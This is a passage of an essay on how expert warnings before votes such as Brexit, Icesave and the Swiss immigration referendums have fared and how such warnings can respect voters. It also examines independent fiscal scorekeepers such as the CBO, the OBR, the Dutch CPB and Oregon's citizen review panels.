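| Born and colleagues | 2018 | 1.7–2.5% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 2021 | 4–6% |
| Springford | Mid-2022 | 5.5% |
| Alabrese and colleagues | 2022 | 5–10% |
| Bloom and colleagues | Early 2025 | 6–8% |

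In *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, the economist Julian Jessop says he thinks the largest of these figures are implausible. He points out that the British economy as a whole has grown by about 12% since 2016, more than those of Germany, France, Italy and Japan, and that another 8% would have made it the fastest-growing G7 economy after the United States. He mainly objects to the choice of comparison countries. The synthetic control excludes Germany and France, while 61% of it is the United States, which has had cheap energy, a large fiscal stimulus and an AI boom. Measured by GDP per head, Britain has done slightly worse than France and slightly better than Germany.

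This is a good reason to distrust the synthetic control, but it weakens the other estimates less. When Bloom and colleagues gave most weight to large economies close to Britain, many of which grew slowly, the gap was still about 6%. Germany and France may also have lost trade because of Brexit, which would make Britain's loss look smaller by comparison. The comparison between firms does not use other countries. Jessop himself says it would be odd to claim that Brexit has had no negative effects, so the dispute is about the size of the loss and how long it will last.

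The OBR estimates that productivity will be 4% lower in the long run, based partly on an assumption that trade will be about 15% lower than it would have been. Jessop thinks trade may be only a few percent lower, because strong exports of services have largely made up for weak trade in goods. For the referendum's tenth anniversary, the Clark Center surveyed panels of American and European economists. Its *Brexit* reports that 90% of the American panel and 95% of the European one, weighted by confidence, agreed that Britain had grown substantially less than it would have inside the EU. But most economists start from the same theory, that trade barriers eventually lower productivity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

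Forecasts made around the time of the vote predicted an average loss of about 4%. Bloom and colleagues call them accurate over five years, because they estimate a loss of 4% to 6% by 2021. This is a little generous, since the economists were forecasting the long run. If the loss has since reached 6% to 8%, the average forecaster correctly warned voters of a loss but underestimated its size. Bloom and colleagues think one reason is that few people expected leaving to be so long and uncertain.

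### What Leave voters got, and what Britons think now

More than a third of the Leave voters in YouGov's 2016 survey would have given up 5% of their income to end net migration from the EU. Migration from the EU fell markedly, as Bloom and colleagues note, but immigration from the rest of the world rose, and Jessop counts Britain among the countries with very high net immigration. Voters who objected specifically to free movement within the EU got what they wanted, but those who wanted fewer immigrants overall did not. Whether they paid more than they were willing to depends on which estimate is right, since a loss of 4% is within what the surveyed voters said they would accept but a loss of 8% may not be.

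The Clark Center reports that, in most polls, a majority of British voters now regard Brexit as a mistake, although they would not necessarily welcome reopening the question. That does not mean that most Leave voters regret their votes, because the electorate has changed. For example, if five million 2016 voters had died, 60% of them Leave voters, and five million young people had replaced them, 70% of whom favoured membership, Leave's lead of about 1.3 million would have become a deficit of about 1.7 million without anyone changing their mind.

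Regret is also weak evidence that voters chose in ignorance. A voter may have expected the economic loss and accepted it, but now regret his vote because of how successive governments negotiated the exit. To distinguish the two, a pollster would have to survey the same people before and after the vote and ask what had disappointed them.

### Iceland's refusal to repay

Icelanders twice voted against a warning, and the outcome was good for them. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki collapsed in October 2008, savers in Britain and the Netherlands lost access to its online accounts, called Icesave. The British and Dutch governments compensated them and asked Iceland to repay nearly €4 billion, about €12,000 per inhabitant. Iceland's parliament approved repayment terms, but the president refused to sign the law, which sent it to a referendum. He also refused to sign a second, cheaper deal, so that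 went to a referendum too.

Supporters of repayment warned that a refusal would cut Iceland off from foreign lenders and damage its relations with the rest of Europe. In March 2010, more than 90% of voters rejected the first deal. Britain and the Netherlands had by then offered better terms, so rejecting the old ones carried little risk. The April 2011 vote was a more serious test, and about 60% voted no.

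The dispute delayed some of the loans in Iceland's rescue programme but did not lead to lasting isolation. In June 2011, two months after the second vote, the government borrowed $1 billion from international investors. In January 2013, the EFTA Court, which hears cases about European market rules in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, ruled in Iceland's favour. The judges held that the rules had required Iceland to set up a deposit-guarantee scheme, but not to pay savers out of public funds when almost its entire banking system had failed. The British and Dutch governments eventually recovered from Landsbanki's remaining assets what they had spent on the guaranteed deposits.

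The outcome shows that the predictions of isolation were exaggerated. It is weaker evidence that voters judged the risk correctly, because nobody knew in 2011 how the judges would rule, and losing the case could have cost Iceland more than the deal. But many opponents thought it wrong in principle for taxpayers to cover a private bank's debts, and some might have accepted a considerable risk to avoid it. The Progressive Party, which had opposed the deals, made large gains in the April 2013 election, and its leader became prime minister. That suggests voters were not angry about the refusal, though the party had also promised mortgage relief.

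### Switzerland outside the European Economic Area

On 6 December 1992, 50.3% of Swiss voters and most cantons rejected membership of the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to non-member countries. The government and much of Swiss business had warned that staying out would leave the country isolated and poorer, and for several years they seemed to be right. Output barely grew between 1991 and 1996, and unemployment, which had been almost unknown, rose to about 5%.

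But the slump had begun before the vote. A property boom had collapsed, and the central bank had kept interest rates high to bring down inflation. Supporters of membership can reply that more foreign competition would have made the economy recover sooner. Opponents can point out that Switzerland remained one of the richest countries in the world. Both arguments depend on an estimate of how Switzerland would have done inside the EEA. Liechtenstein, which uses the Swiss franc and belongs to the same customs area, voted to join a week later and prospered. But it is a principality of about 30,000 people with a large financial industry, which makes it a poor guide for Switzerland.

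The test also ended early, because in 1999 Switzerland signed agreements with the EU that gave it much of the market access it had turned down. They took effect in 2002, so exclusion lasted about a decade, and nobody can say what permanent exclusion would have cost. Later votes suggest that the Swiss had wanted access without integration. In 2000, 67% of voters approved the agreements, and a year later 77% rejected a proposal to start talks on joining the EU.

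### Immigration votes in Switzerland and a separation vote in Alberta

In February 2014, 50.3% of Swiss voters accepted an initiative to limit immigration through annual quotas. The government had warned that quotas would violate its agreement with the EU on the free movement of people. If that agreement ended, six others would automatically end with it. Within weeks, the EU suspended talks on Switzerland's part in its research and student-exchange programmes.

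The EU went no further, because parliament never introduced the quotas. In December 2016, it passed a much milder law to help local jobseekers compete for vacancies in occupations with high unemployment, and all seven agreements survived. The government's main warning, which was about quotas, was therefore never tested. Voters who had knowingly accepted the risk in return for quotas had reason to feel cheated. In 2020, however, 62% of voters rejected a proposal to end free movement, so by then most were evidently unwilling to give up the agreements.

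On 14 June 2026, Swiss voters faced a similar warning and voted in line with it, rejecting a Swiss People's Party proposal to keep the population below ten million, if necessary by ending free movement. *Six takeaways from Switzerland's population cap vote* (Jaberg, Turuban and Romy, 2026) reports that 55% voted against the plan, which it says "risked tensions with Brussels". Even so, concerns about immigration remain widespread, according to the political analyst Urs Bieri, cited in *Swiss say 'no' to population cap but want solutions-driven debate on migration* (Rigendinger, 2026).

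The two proposals were different, so the result doesn't show that the Swiss had learned from 2014. A fixed ceiling on the population is less flexible than quotas that the government can adjust each year, and an employer short of staff could reject it without considering the EU's reaction. Because voters rejected the ceiling, nobody will find out how the EU would have reacted to it.

As with the population cap, voters in the Canadian province of Alberta sided with the warnings when they voted on separation on 19 October 2026. Turnout on the separation question was 70.4%, according to Elections Alberta's *Referendum Official Results* (2026), and Global News' *Alberta referendum saw 70.4% turnout* reports that three-quarters of voters chose to stay in Canada. Opponents of separation had argued that it would create economic uncertainty and burden the province with debt, according to CityNews'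 *Albertans back remaining in Canada in historic referendum vote* (2026). Such campaign claims are harder to check than a forecast with a figure and a date.

Albertans, too, voted only indirectly on independence. They chose between staying in Canada and holding a second, binding referendum, so someone could vote for the second referendum without wanting to leave. KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) quotes no forecast of what separation would cost, but reports that some people supported another referendum to express frustration with the federal government. Anyone who later judges whether these people got what they wanted will have to count them separately from committed separatists.

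### How much these cases can show

Voters rejected expert warnings about Brexit, Icesave, the EEA and immigration quotas. The long-run warning about Brexit was broadly right, and the warning that Iceland would be isolated was largely wrong. The other two warnings can't be judged clearly, because the economic effect of staying out of the EEA is still disputed and Switzerland never tried the quotas. The chance that exactly one of two such warnings comes true is 32%, whether they come true 80% of the time or only 20%. So the results are compatible with experts being very reliable or very unreliable.

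Referendums decided against expert warnings are also an unrepresentative sample. People remember these votes because they were dramatic, and a warning that voters heed is rarely tested. If voters have any ability to recognise a bad warning, the ones they reject will be worse than average. For example, if 70 out of 100 warnings were sound, and voters rejected 20% of the sound ones and half of the unsound ones, the rejected warnings would include 14 sound ones and 15 unsound ones. Someone who studied only those would conclude that experts are right less than half the time, when they are right 70% of the time.

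Switzerland could provide a better sample, because the government's booklets often estimate what a proposal will cost. Researchers could compare the estimated and actual costs of every proposal that passed over several decades, including those now forgotten. This would work best for spending and tax revenue, which appear in the public accounts, and much less well for effects on growth. Anyone who wants to delay a vote because of a forecast should be able to cite such a record, because Mill let the officer seize the traveller only when the danger was certain.

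## When a warning respects its audience and when it does not

Experts with a poor record may still warn voters, because a warning stops nobody from doing anything. Many philosophers go further and treat giving reasons as the respectful alternative to paternalism, because they think it shows respect for the other person's ability to reason (Fleisje 2023, *Paternalistic persuasion*). Mill, too, allowed others to reason and plead with a man who is about to harm only himself.

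### Peter and Claire

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that giving reasons can itself be paternalistic. Galley (2026) quotes Tsai's main example at length in *The Ethics of Persuasion*. Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, doubts that she will consider everything she should. With a month left before she must decide, he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about both professions. He makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and nothing she says could change his mind.

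Tsai considers persuasion paternalistic if the persuader distrusts the other person's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, conveys this distrust to her, and intrudes on her thinking so that she cannot work through the reasons herself. Peter does all of this, even if his figures are correct and law would suit Claire better. McKenna (2025) explains in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* why being right doesn't excuse him. Claire feels the force of the reasons, but she also feels pressure because they come from her father. She may end up basing her choice between law and philosophy on whether she wants to please or defy him, rather than on the merits of each.

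Harter's *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) agrees with Tsai that giving reasons can be objectionable but disagrees about why. On his reading, Tsai thinks it undermines the value of the person's life, whereas Harter argues that the wrong is acting against her will. This seems to make Claire's wishes decisive. Her father could have presented all his statistics without wronging her if she had asked for his opinion, but even a few polite words might have wronged her if she had asked him to keep out of it.

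Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Peter's behaviour falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. This is plausible, since Peter isn't really reasoning with his daughter if he won't listen to her answer. But Claire might still feel insulted by a more open-minded Peter if he turned up on the first evening because he expected her to get it wrong.

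Galley replies that distrusting someone, conveying that distrust and intruding are all matters of degree. Anyone who tries to change another person's mind must distrust her judgment a little, or he would have no reason to speak. If Peter had thought only that Claire might have missed a particular article, and had asked her what she made of it, she would have had little to resent. This reply is the most useful one for anyone writing a warning, because the writer can control how much distrust the warning conveys.

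### Managing what people learn

Bondy also argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic. Epistemic paternalism means managing what people learn, without their consent, to improve their beliefs. Judges practise it when they keep jurors from hearing about a defendant's past misconduct. Breakey (2023) writes in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* that Goldman's definition covers any case in which people who control information use their own judgment to improve an audience's beliefs instead of letting the audience judge for itself.

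It is hard to keep this separate from ordinary paternalism. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock asks what makes an improvement in someone's beliefs valuable enough to justify interfering with her. If the answer is that she will be better off, the interference looks like ordinary paternalism. Bondy's description may fit Peter's method, but Peter wants to improve his daughter Claire's knowledge of legal salaries in order to get her into law school. Similarly, a government that warns voters about a tariff is not trying to teach them economics for its own sake.

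An honest warning adds to what people know. A warner becomes an epistemic paternalist when he leaves out something true because he fears what people will do with it. McKenna discusses a defense of such paternalism by the philosopher Stephen John. If a policymaker would dismiss a properly qualified climate estimate as too complex, John thinks a scientist may be justified in giving a single figure that is more precise than the evidence warrants. McKenna objects that many people who reject scientific claims already suspect scientists of hiding things, so the practice may entrench their distrust.

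Joshi adds in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that pieces of evidence interact in complex ways, which makes it unusually hard to know whether managing one of them will leave people better informed overall. For example, Swiss voters who learned in 2024 that their government had overestimated future pension spending may have trusted its next booklet less, even where the booklet was right.

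### When the audience is a people

Tsai's conditions are harder to meet when the audience is a people, because a leaflet sent to every household implies no judgment of any particular reader. Turner (2024) argues similarly in *Paternalism at a Distance* that paternalistic laws carry less risk of stigma than interference by a friend because they single nobody out. He adds that officials must still reassure citizens that officials don't consider themselves better people. A government would lose the advantage of singling nobody out if it sent the leaflet only to districts it considered gullible, or if it had an AI system write a different warning for each voter.

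A voter can also throw away a leaflet more easily than a person can avoid their father. Claire's career is hers to choose, but a voter helps to choose for everyone else, so other people have an interest in his knowing what he is voting for.

Voters differ in whether they want to be warned. Dan, who turns off the radio whenever the economists' forecast comes on, does not, while others would be grateful. On Harter's account, either choice therefore wrongs someone, because a public warning goes against Dan's will and silence goes against the will of everyone who would have listened. Silence is the more serious wrong, since Dan can leave the radio off but nobody can read a forecast that officials withhold. His reluctance is a reason to make the warning easy to avoid, but it does not justify withholding it from everyone.

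Joshi (2024) argues in *The Duty to Listen* that citizens have a duty to listen to one another's arguments and contest them. This gives Dan even less ground to object to being warned. He may still ignore some warnings, because the duty is imperfect, meaning that people have some choice about when to fulfil it.

Staying silent can also insult people. Galley imagines David, a professor who stops at a diner on his way to give academics a lecture on vaccine misinformation. His pregnant waitress tells him that she will refuse all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science. David is about to present the opposing evidence in his lecture, but he says nothing to her because he considers her incapable of following it. Galley calls this paternalistic, since David substitutes his own judgment of her competence for hers. His silence would not be paternalistic if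 he just wanted to drink his coffee in peace. An official who suppresses a forecast because "people won't understand it" treats a whole electorate as David treats the waitress, including the many voters who would have understood it.

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall is more worried about speaking up. He argues that people often hold on to political beliefs for personal reasons, such as keeping their place among friends and family, and take pride in those beliefs as evidence of their good judgment. A persuader who ignores the personal reasons is insensitive, one who points them out is uncivil, and one who works around them without saying so is manipulative. Marshall still thinks persuasion can be justified overall. A warning avoids some of this difficulty because it doesn't have to challenge what people care about. Ann, who would give up 5% of her income for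 the proposal, can accept the economists' entire forecast and still vote for the proposal.

### Warnings and threats

Whether a prediction of harm is a warning or a threat depends on who controls the harm. An officer who tells the traveller that he will end up in the river is warning him if the bridge is rotten, but threatening him if the officer means to push him in. The prediction may be true in both cases.

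A soft paternalist has a special reason to object to threats. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* (Brown, 2024) notes that coercion typically works through threats and makes a person's actions less voluntary even when it does not mislead him. Officials who threaten voters may therefore leave them less free to choose, even while making them better informed about the consequences.

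Suppose the national government tells the province voting on its property tax that it will lose its railway subsidy if it abolishes the tax. If ministers decide who gets the subsidy and would withdraw it to punish the province, they are presenting a threat as a forecast, even though the forecast may be very accurate because they can make it come true.

The hospital warning is harder to classify because the province's own officials would close the hospital. They control which service closes, but they can't spend money they no longer collect. An honest warning would give the size of the shortfall separately from the cut officials would make and their reasons for choosing it. One test for a concealed threat is whether they would make the same cut if voters had never heard about it in advance. They would if closing the hospital did less damage than any other cut of the same size, but probably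 not if they chose it to frighten people on the coast.

Foreign governments often control part of the harm as well. When the Swiss government said in 2014 that immigration quotas would put its agreements with the EU at risk, that was a warning, because it could not decide how the EU would respond. The same words from an EU official would have been partly a threat. But the EU had a right to decide which agreements it would keep, and Swiss voters were better off knowing its intentions. An official in that position should say "we will end the agreement" rather than "the agreement will end", so that voters can see that the harm depends on the EU's decision and ask whether it would really go through with it.

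### True statements that mislead

Suppose that closing a pumping station would raise a town's chance of a serious flood from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 each year. Opponents of the closure can say it would double the risk, while supporters can say the town would still have a 99.8% chance of avoiding a serious flood each year, compared with 99.9% now. These statements describe the same change, but the first sounds alarming and the second trivial. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one serious flood would rise from about 3% to about 6%, which gives a different impression again.

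No wording is perfectly neutral, but officials can give the risk before and after the change, over the same period, and add the 30-year figures for people who expect to stay in the town. If they instead pick whichever wording will produce the vote they want, they are nudging voters at best.

Leaving out a fact can mislead people more than framing does. In one form of this, which Breakey calls "rational manipulation", a persuader sincerely believes her conclusion but deliberately leaves out a fact that might lead her listener to reject it. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Breakey points out that the persuader could not tell him what she was doing and still succeed, because her case persuades him partly by seeming complete.

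Brown thinks public health messages often work this way. She imagines an anti-smoking campaign that tells readers how much smokers' illnesses cost the health service, then lists other things the money could pay for, such as school meals. Every statement could be true, yet readers may conclude that if people stop smoking, the savings will go to school meals.

Whether an omission is manipulative depends on what people expect from the speaker. Voters don't expect a campaign poster to list the other side's arguments, and they know to look elsewhere for them. They expect a fuller account from a finance ministry. Breakey advises particular caution when the speaker's role is ambiguous. George Osborne's role was ambiguous in 2016, because readers of the Treasury's forecast could not easily tell whether he was speaking as an advocate or as an official.

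### Conditions for a respectful warning

A respectful warning has to be true, because a soft paternalist warns voters so that they will know what they are choosing. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, disagrees, at least for urgent scientific matters. He argues that in bad circumstances falsehoods can be indispensable for educating the public, and that under the right conditions they don't undermine people's autonomy or democratic accountability. Some simplifications are surely harmless, but a falsehood that affects how people vote creates the same kind of ignorance that the warning was meant to remove.

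The warning should also state how uncertain its claims are, and a range of figures may not be enough. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, points out that scientists may have to settle some uncertainties using values their audience does not share. A forecaster who chose pessimistic assumptions for fear of missing a slump should say so and show the forecast under more optimistic ones.

People who warn voters should also disclose their interests. Voters need to know who paid for the forecast, whether its publisher is campaigning for one side, and whether the publisher would help cause the harm. A forecaster with an interest in the result may still be right, but disclosure lets voters decide how closely to check the figures.

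People also need a chance to reply. Galley objects to persuaders who expect others to appreciate their reasons but won't let them argue back. A people can't argue back with one voice, so forecasters should publish their assumptions, answer critics in public and correct any mistakes before the vote. Peter should have waited before giving Claire his statistics, but officials should publish a forecast early, because nobody has time to examine one that appears the day before a referendum.

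Finally, officials should stop repeating a warning once people have heard it. Fleisje describes a patient in a Norwegian hospital who needed a kidney stone operation and wanted a general anaesthetic, because he dreaded both the needle for a spinal block and being awake. The doctor took his fears seriously but kept arguing for the spinal block until he hesitantly agreed. Fleisje contrasts him with a cancer patient who changed her mind about a drug after her doctor explained how to limit its side effects. She apparently came to want the treatment, while the man with the kidney stone seems to have given in. Voters are better protected than he was, because they can appear to agree with a canvasser and still vote as they like in secret. But officials who keep pressing people who already understand the warning are dismissing their preferences, as Fleisje thinks the doctor did.

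Feinberg's advice to keep confronting smokers with the facts makes sense while people don't yet know them. But some voters know a forecast within a week and others still haven't heard it after a month, so officials who repeat it for the second group will pester the first. Officials can decide when to stop by surveying whether voters know what the forecast says, not whether they agree with it. If nine in ten voters can state the predicted loss and support for the proposal hasn't changed, officials should stop buying airtime and keep the forecast easy to find for the rest.

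## Independent offices and citizen panels that inform without deciding

Officials who warn voters often want a particular result, which gives voters a reason to doubt their figures. Some countries therefore have an independent public body produce the figures, with no say in the decision. In Washington, people call such a body a scorekeeper because it estimates what each proposal would cost without voting on it. Oregon has asked small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, to study a proposal and write a page about it for everyone else.

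### From a bill to a published estimate

The US Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 to have an alternative to the figures from the president's budget office. The CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, and *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains how it does this. While a committee is still drafting a bill, analysts may give it confidential preliminary estimates, so members can change an expensive clause before anyone else sees it. For the formal estimate, the analysts go by the bill's text, even if its sponsors meant something else. They estimate how people would respond, such as how many would claim a new benefit, and compare future spending and revenue under the bill with what they would be under existing law, usually over five or ten years. They aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes.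 The CBO sends the estimate to the bill's sponsors and the committees, and soon afterwards puts it online with an explanation of how the analysts reached it.

The CBO publishes about a thousand of these estimates a year. It never adds a recommendation because, in its view, choosing a policy involves value judgments it should not make.

Twice a year, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), founded in 2010, produces the five-year forecast that the government uses, and it judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules, which are its self-imposed limits on borrowing and debt. According to *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, the law entitles the OBR to any government information it reasonably needs.

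In the Netherlands, the government must use the forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates made by the Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, or CPB. The CPB also costs parties' manifestos before elections, at the parties' request. Laura van Geest, who used to run the CPB, says in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that a party has to spell out each policy in great detail and that the work takes months. The Dutch say a party can lose by doing it badly but hardly ever wins because of it. Van Geest thinks the main benefit comes after the election, when parties that have costed their plans find it easier to agree on a coalition programme.

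She and Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, advised against giving the OBR this task. Elmendorf argued that campaign promises, unlike bills, are rarely written out in full, so analysts have to fill in the details and can no longer be purely objective. Referendum proposals are sometimes just as vague. An analyst asked in 2016 to estimate the cost of leaving the European Union first had to guess what trade agreement would follow.

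### The 2017 health bill

In March 2017, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed to replace much of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law known as Obamacare. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that under their bill, 24 million more people would be uninsured in 2026 than under existing law, and deficits would fall by $337 billion over ten years. The bill's supporters had spent the previous week attacking the CBO's record, before they could read the estimate, as Kelsey reported in *5 takeaways from the CBO's analysis of the Republican health care plan* (2017).

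The sponsors then changed the bill, and the CBO estimated its effects again.

| Date of estimate | Version of the bill | More people uninsured in 2026 | Fall in deficits over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | As two committees approved it | 24 million | $337 billion |
| 23 March | After the first changes | 24 million | $151 billion |
| 24 May | As the House passed it | 23 million | $119 billion |

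The first changes gave up more than half the savings. They left the effect on coverage much the same, according to *Revised GOP health bill still leaves 24M more uninsured after decade* (Parks, Hansler and colleagues, 2017). The sponsors evidently did not respond to the most famous number in the debate by writing a bill that covered many more people. On 4 May, the House passed a further revision by 217 votes to 213 without waiting for an estimate of it. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, said the Senate would wait for one, according to PBS.

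Senate Republicans wrote their own version, which the CBO expected to leave 22 million more people uninsured. Senator Susan Collins cited the CBO's analysis when she announced that she would oppose it. The last attempt, a much narrower repeal, failed by 51 votes to 49 on 28 July. Collins voted against it with two other Republicans, Lisa Murkowski and John McCain, and all the Democrats. McCain complained that his party had bypassed the normal committee process and had no adequate replacement for the existing law.

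If any of the three had voted the other way, the vice president could have broken the tie and passed the repeal, so the estimates changed the result if they changed even one of those votes. But Collins might have opposed the bill anyway and cited the CBO because its figures supported her. We can credit the CBO with giving both sides a common figure to argue about and at least one senator a public reason for her vote, but not with defeating the bill, which the House had passed after two months of headlines about the 24 million.

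No one can check the 24 million figure either, because the bill never became law. The figure combined people who would have lost insurance they wanted with people who would have dropped it once there was no penalty for being uninsured. The CBO explained this in its estimate, but few headlines included it. A soft paternalist would care about the difference, since a healthy adult who knowingly goes without insurance is making his own choice. The total was probably also too high. In 2018, the CBO cut by about a third its estimate of how many people would go without insurance if Congress removed the penalty.

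### How accurate the forecasts are

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must by law assess its own accuracy at least once a year. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares three forecasts of government borrowing in the financial year 2024–25 with the £152 billion actually borrowed. The OBR forecast £85 billion in March 2023 and £87 billion in March 2024. The closest forecast was the oldest, a scenario from July 2020, early in the pandemic, which put borrowing at £116 billion. But that scenario underestimated spending by £216 billion and revenue by £180 billion, and the two errors mostly cancelled out.

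The OBR's March 2024 forecast was almost exactly right about revenue but £64 billion too low on spending. Part of the error was misjudgment, because inflation and interest rates stayed higher than the OBR had expected. Another part arose because a new government decided that autumn to spend more, and the OBR has to base its forecasts on policies ministers have already announced. Anyone who judges a forecaster by its track record, as Goldman recommends, has to separate these causes. Someone who only compared £87 billion with £152 billion would be blaming the OBR for a decision the government had not yet made when the OBR published its forecast.

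Errors of this size matter because governments leave themselves so little room. City AM's *Labour peer tells Reeves not to use headroom as 'piggy bank'* reports that Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, left £9.9 billion to spare against one of her fiscal rules in her first Budget, and that small changes in the OBR's forecasts later led her to raise taxes. In City AM's *Former OBR chair takes aim at Rachel Reeves' fiscal rules*, Richard Hughes, who chaired the OBR until December 2025, contrasts such small margins with a forecasting error of nearly £50 billion. If £50 billion is the standard deviation of the errors, and they follow a normal distribution, a chancellor with £9.9 billion to spare has about a 58% chance of meeting her rule, compared with 50% if she had nothing to spare. A government that raises taxes to restore such a margin is reacting to a difference much smaller than the forecasting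 error.

### Whether the offices change budgets

Economists call bodies like these fiscal councils, and most of the research on their effects compares countries that have one with countries that don't. In one such comparison, Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that governments with a fiscal council produced more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts and complied better with their fiscal rules. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites academic studies as evidence that fiscal councils also reduce government borrowing costs. That is plausible, because lenders have less reason to fear hidden deficits when someone independent checks the figures. But a government that is already careful with money is more likely to set up a council and give it real independence, so some of the difference between countries may have existed without the councils.

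John Grady, a member of the Treasury Committee, suggested that manifesto costing helps explain why Dutch public debt is about 45% of GDP, while Britain's is about 100% and America's is higher still. Three countries are far too few to show this. But America's debt is high even though the Congressional Budget Office has published estimates for half a century, so a respected scorekeeper is not enough by itself to keep debt down.

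In September 2022, the British government under Liz Truss announced large tax cuts without publishing an assessment of them by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Interest rates on government debt jumped, the government reversed most of the cuts, and Truss resigned within weeks. Investors were reacting to the missing forecast, but also to tax cuts that the government had not said how it would pay for, and an OBR report showing a huge deficit might have alarmed them just as much. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of the OBR's value than its supporters claim. It does show that ministers who bypass an independent forecaster may still face lenders who want a forecast.

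### Information printed for every voter

The CBO and the OBR write mainly for politicians. Several American states also give voters an estimate. In California, the legislature's nonpartisan analyst estimates the fiscal effect of each statewide measure, and a short version appears on the ballot. In Colorado, a question about a tax increase must begin with how many dollars a year the tax would raise. Dan, who turns off the radio whenever the forecast comes on, would have trouble avoiding an estimate printed on his ballot.

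But a ballot has little room, so whoever designs the line strongly influences what voters think about. Since 2021, Colorado law has required questions about cutting state taxes to name the three largest areas of state spending and warn that the cut will reduce their funding. That seems fairer than mentioning only the saving to taxpayers. Yet legislators might protect those three areas and cut something smaller, in which case the ballot would have warned voters about losses that never came. As with the hospital warning, the line should state the lost revenue separately from any cuts.

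The effect of these statements on votes is hard to measure because everyone in a state gets the same ballot. Researchers know more about Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010. A panel of about two dozen voters, selected at random to match the state's population, spends several days studying one ballot measure. The panellists question independent experts and campaigners from both sides, then write a one-page statement of what they found and the best arguments for and against the measure. The state prints this statement in the pamphlet it posts to voters before the election.

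One of the first panels studied Measure 73, which set long minimum sentences for certain repeat sex offenders and jail terms for repeat drunk drivers. The panellists opposed it by 21 to 3. In an online experiment by John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues, Oregon voters who read the panel's page knew more about the measure, and were less likely to support it, than those who did not. A telephone survey found a similar link between using the page and voting no, though with some mixed results. People who read voters' pamphlets may also differ from other people in ways that a survey misses.

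Measure 73 nevertheless passed with 57% of the vote. This result is consistent with the experiment, because the experiment made people read the page, while many voters never opened the pamphlet. If reading the page lowers support by 20 percentage points but only a quarter of voters read it, statewide support falls by 5 points.

The experiment also doesn't show why readers changed their minds. The page included the panellists' vote as well as facts and arguments. Some readers may have become better informed, for example by learning that the measure covered more offenders than they had thought, while others may simply have copied the 21. Copying can be sensible, since the 21 had spent days on a question that a reader may have considered for ten minutes, but it means the panel is advising those readers as well as informing them.

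A close vote by a panel of only 24 people is poor advice, because the margin of error is about 20 points either way. In the same year, another panel supported Measure 74, on medical marijuana dispensaries, by 13 to 11, and voters rejected it. A page that gave a panel's findings and arguments but left out the tally would keep most of what readers can learn from the panel.

### What a score leaves out

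Scorekeepers influence decisions partly by choosing what to count. The CBO measured the health bill's effect on deficits and insurance coverage, so people argued about those. They talked less about its effect on patients' lifespans and waiting times for treatment, which matter at least as much but are harder to predict.

The period that an estimate covers also affects which policies look good. Suppose a training programme costs £1 billion a year for five years and then brings in £2 billion a year in extra tax. It appears to lose £5 billion over the first five years, but gains £5 billion over ten. The OBR's main forecast runs for five years, and Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee that he would prefer a longer one, because infrastructure, tax cuts and rising debt can all have effects that appear only later. The committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) recommends an additional ten-year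 forecast. The fiscal rules would still depend on the five-year forecast, though, so ministers would have less reason to pay attention to the longer one.

Independent offices can leave out small effects altogether. The OBR counts a policy's effect on the economy's productive capacity only if it amounts to at least 0.1% by the fifth year. Ten separate reforms that each added 0.06% would therefore count for nothing, although together they would add 0.6%. Van Geest defended leaving out very small effects because the uncertainty in the forecast is much larger. She also said that Dutch parties often ask why spending on education doesn't earn them "growth points", and that the evidence for a precise figure is too thin. That is a sound reason not to invent a figure, but readers may think a missing figure means no effect, and a party that wants a good score has a reason to spend the money on something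 the CPB can measure.

Politicians also learn to design policies for the score. Van Geest said that in the last round of manifesto costings, the CPB replaced decimals with up or down arrows so that nobody would make too much of tiny differences. The parties soon realised that a change of 0.1 or 0.2 was enough to turn an arrow upwards.

A scorekeeper can limit this influence by listing the important effects it has not estimated. The CBO already describes some effects in words when it cannot put a number on them. For the province voting on its property tax, the list might include the longer journey to the inland hospital, which would not appear in a budget estimate.

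### Attacks and protections in 2025 and 2026

During the debate over the Republicans' tax and spending bill in 2025, Donald Trump called the CBO "very hostile" and House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "notorious for getting it wrong", according to AP's *He's the budget scorekeeper for Congress. Lately, it's been a tough job* (2025). The CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, replied that it had no agenda. Both parties attack the CBO when it assesses their main priorities, and its director has limited legal protection. The leaders of the two chambers appoint the director for four years without regard to party, but either chamber can remove him by resolution.

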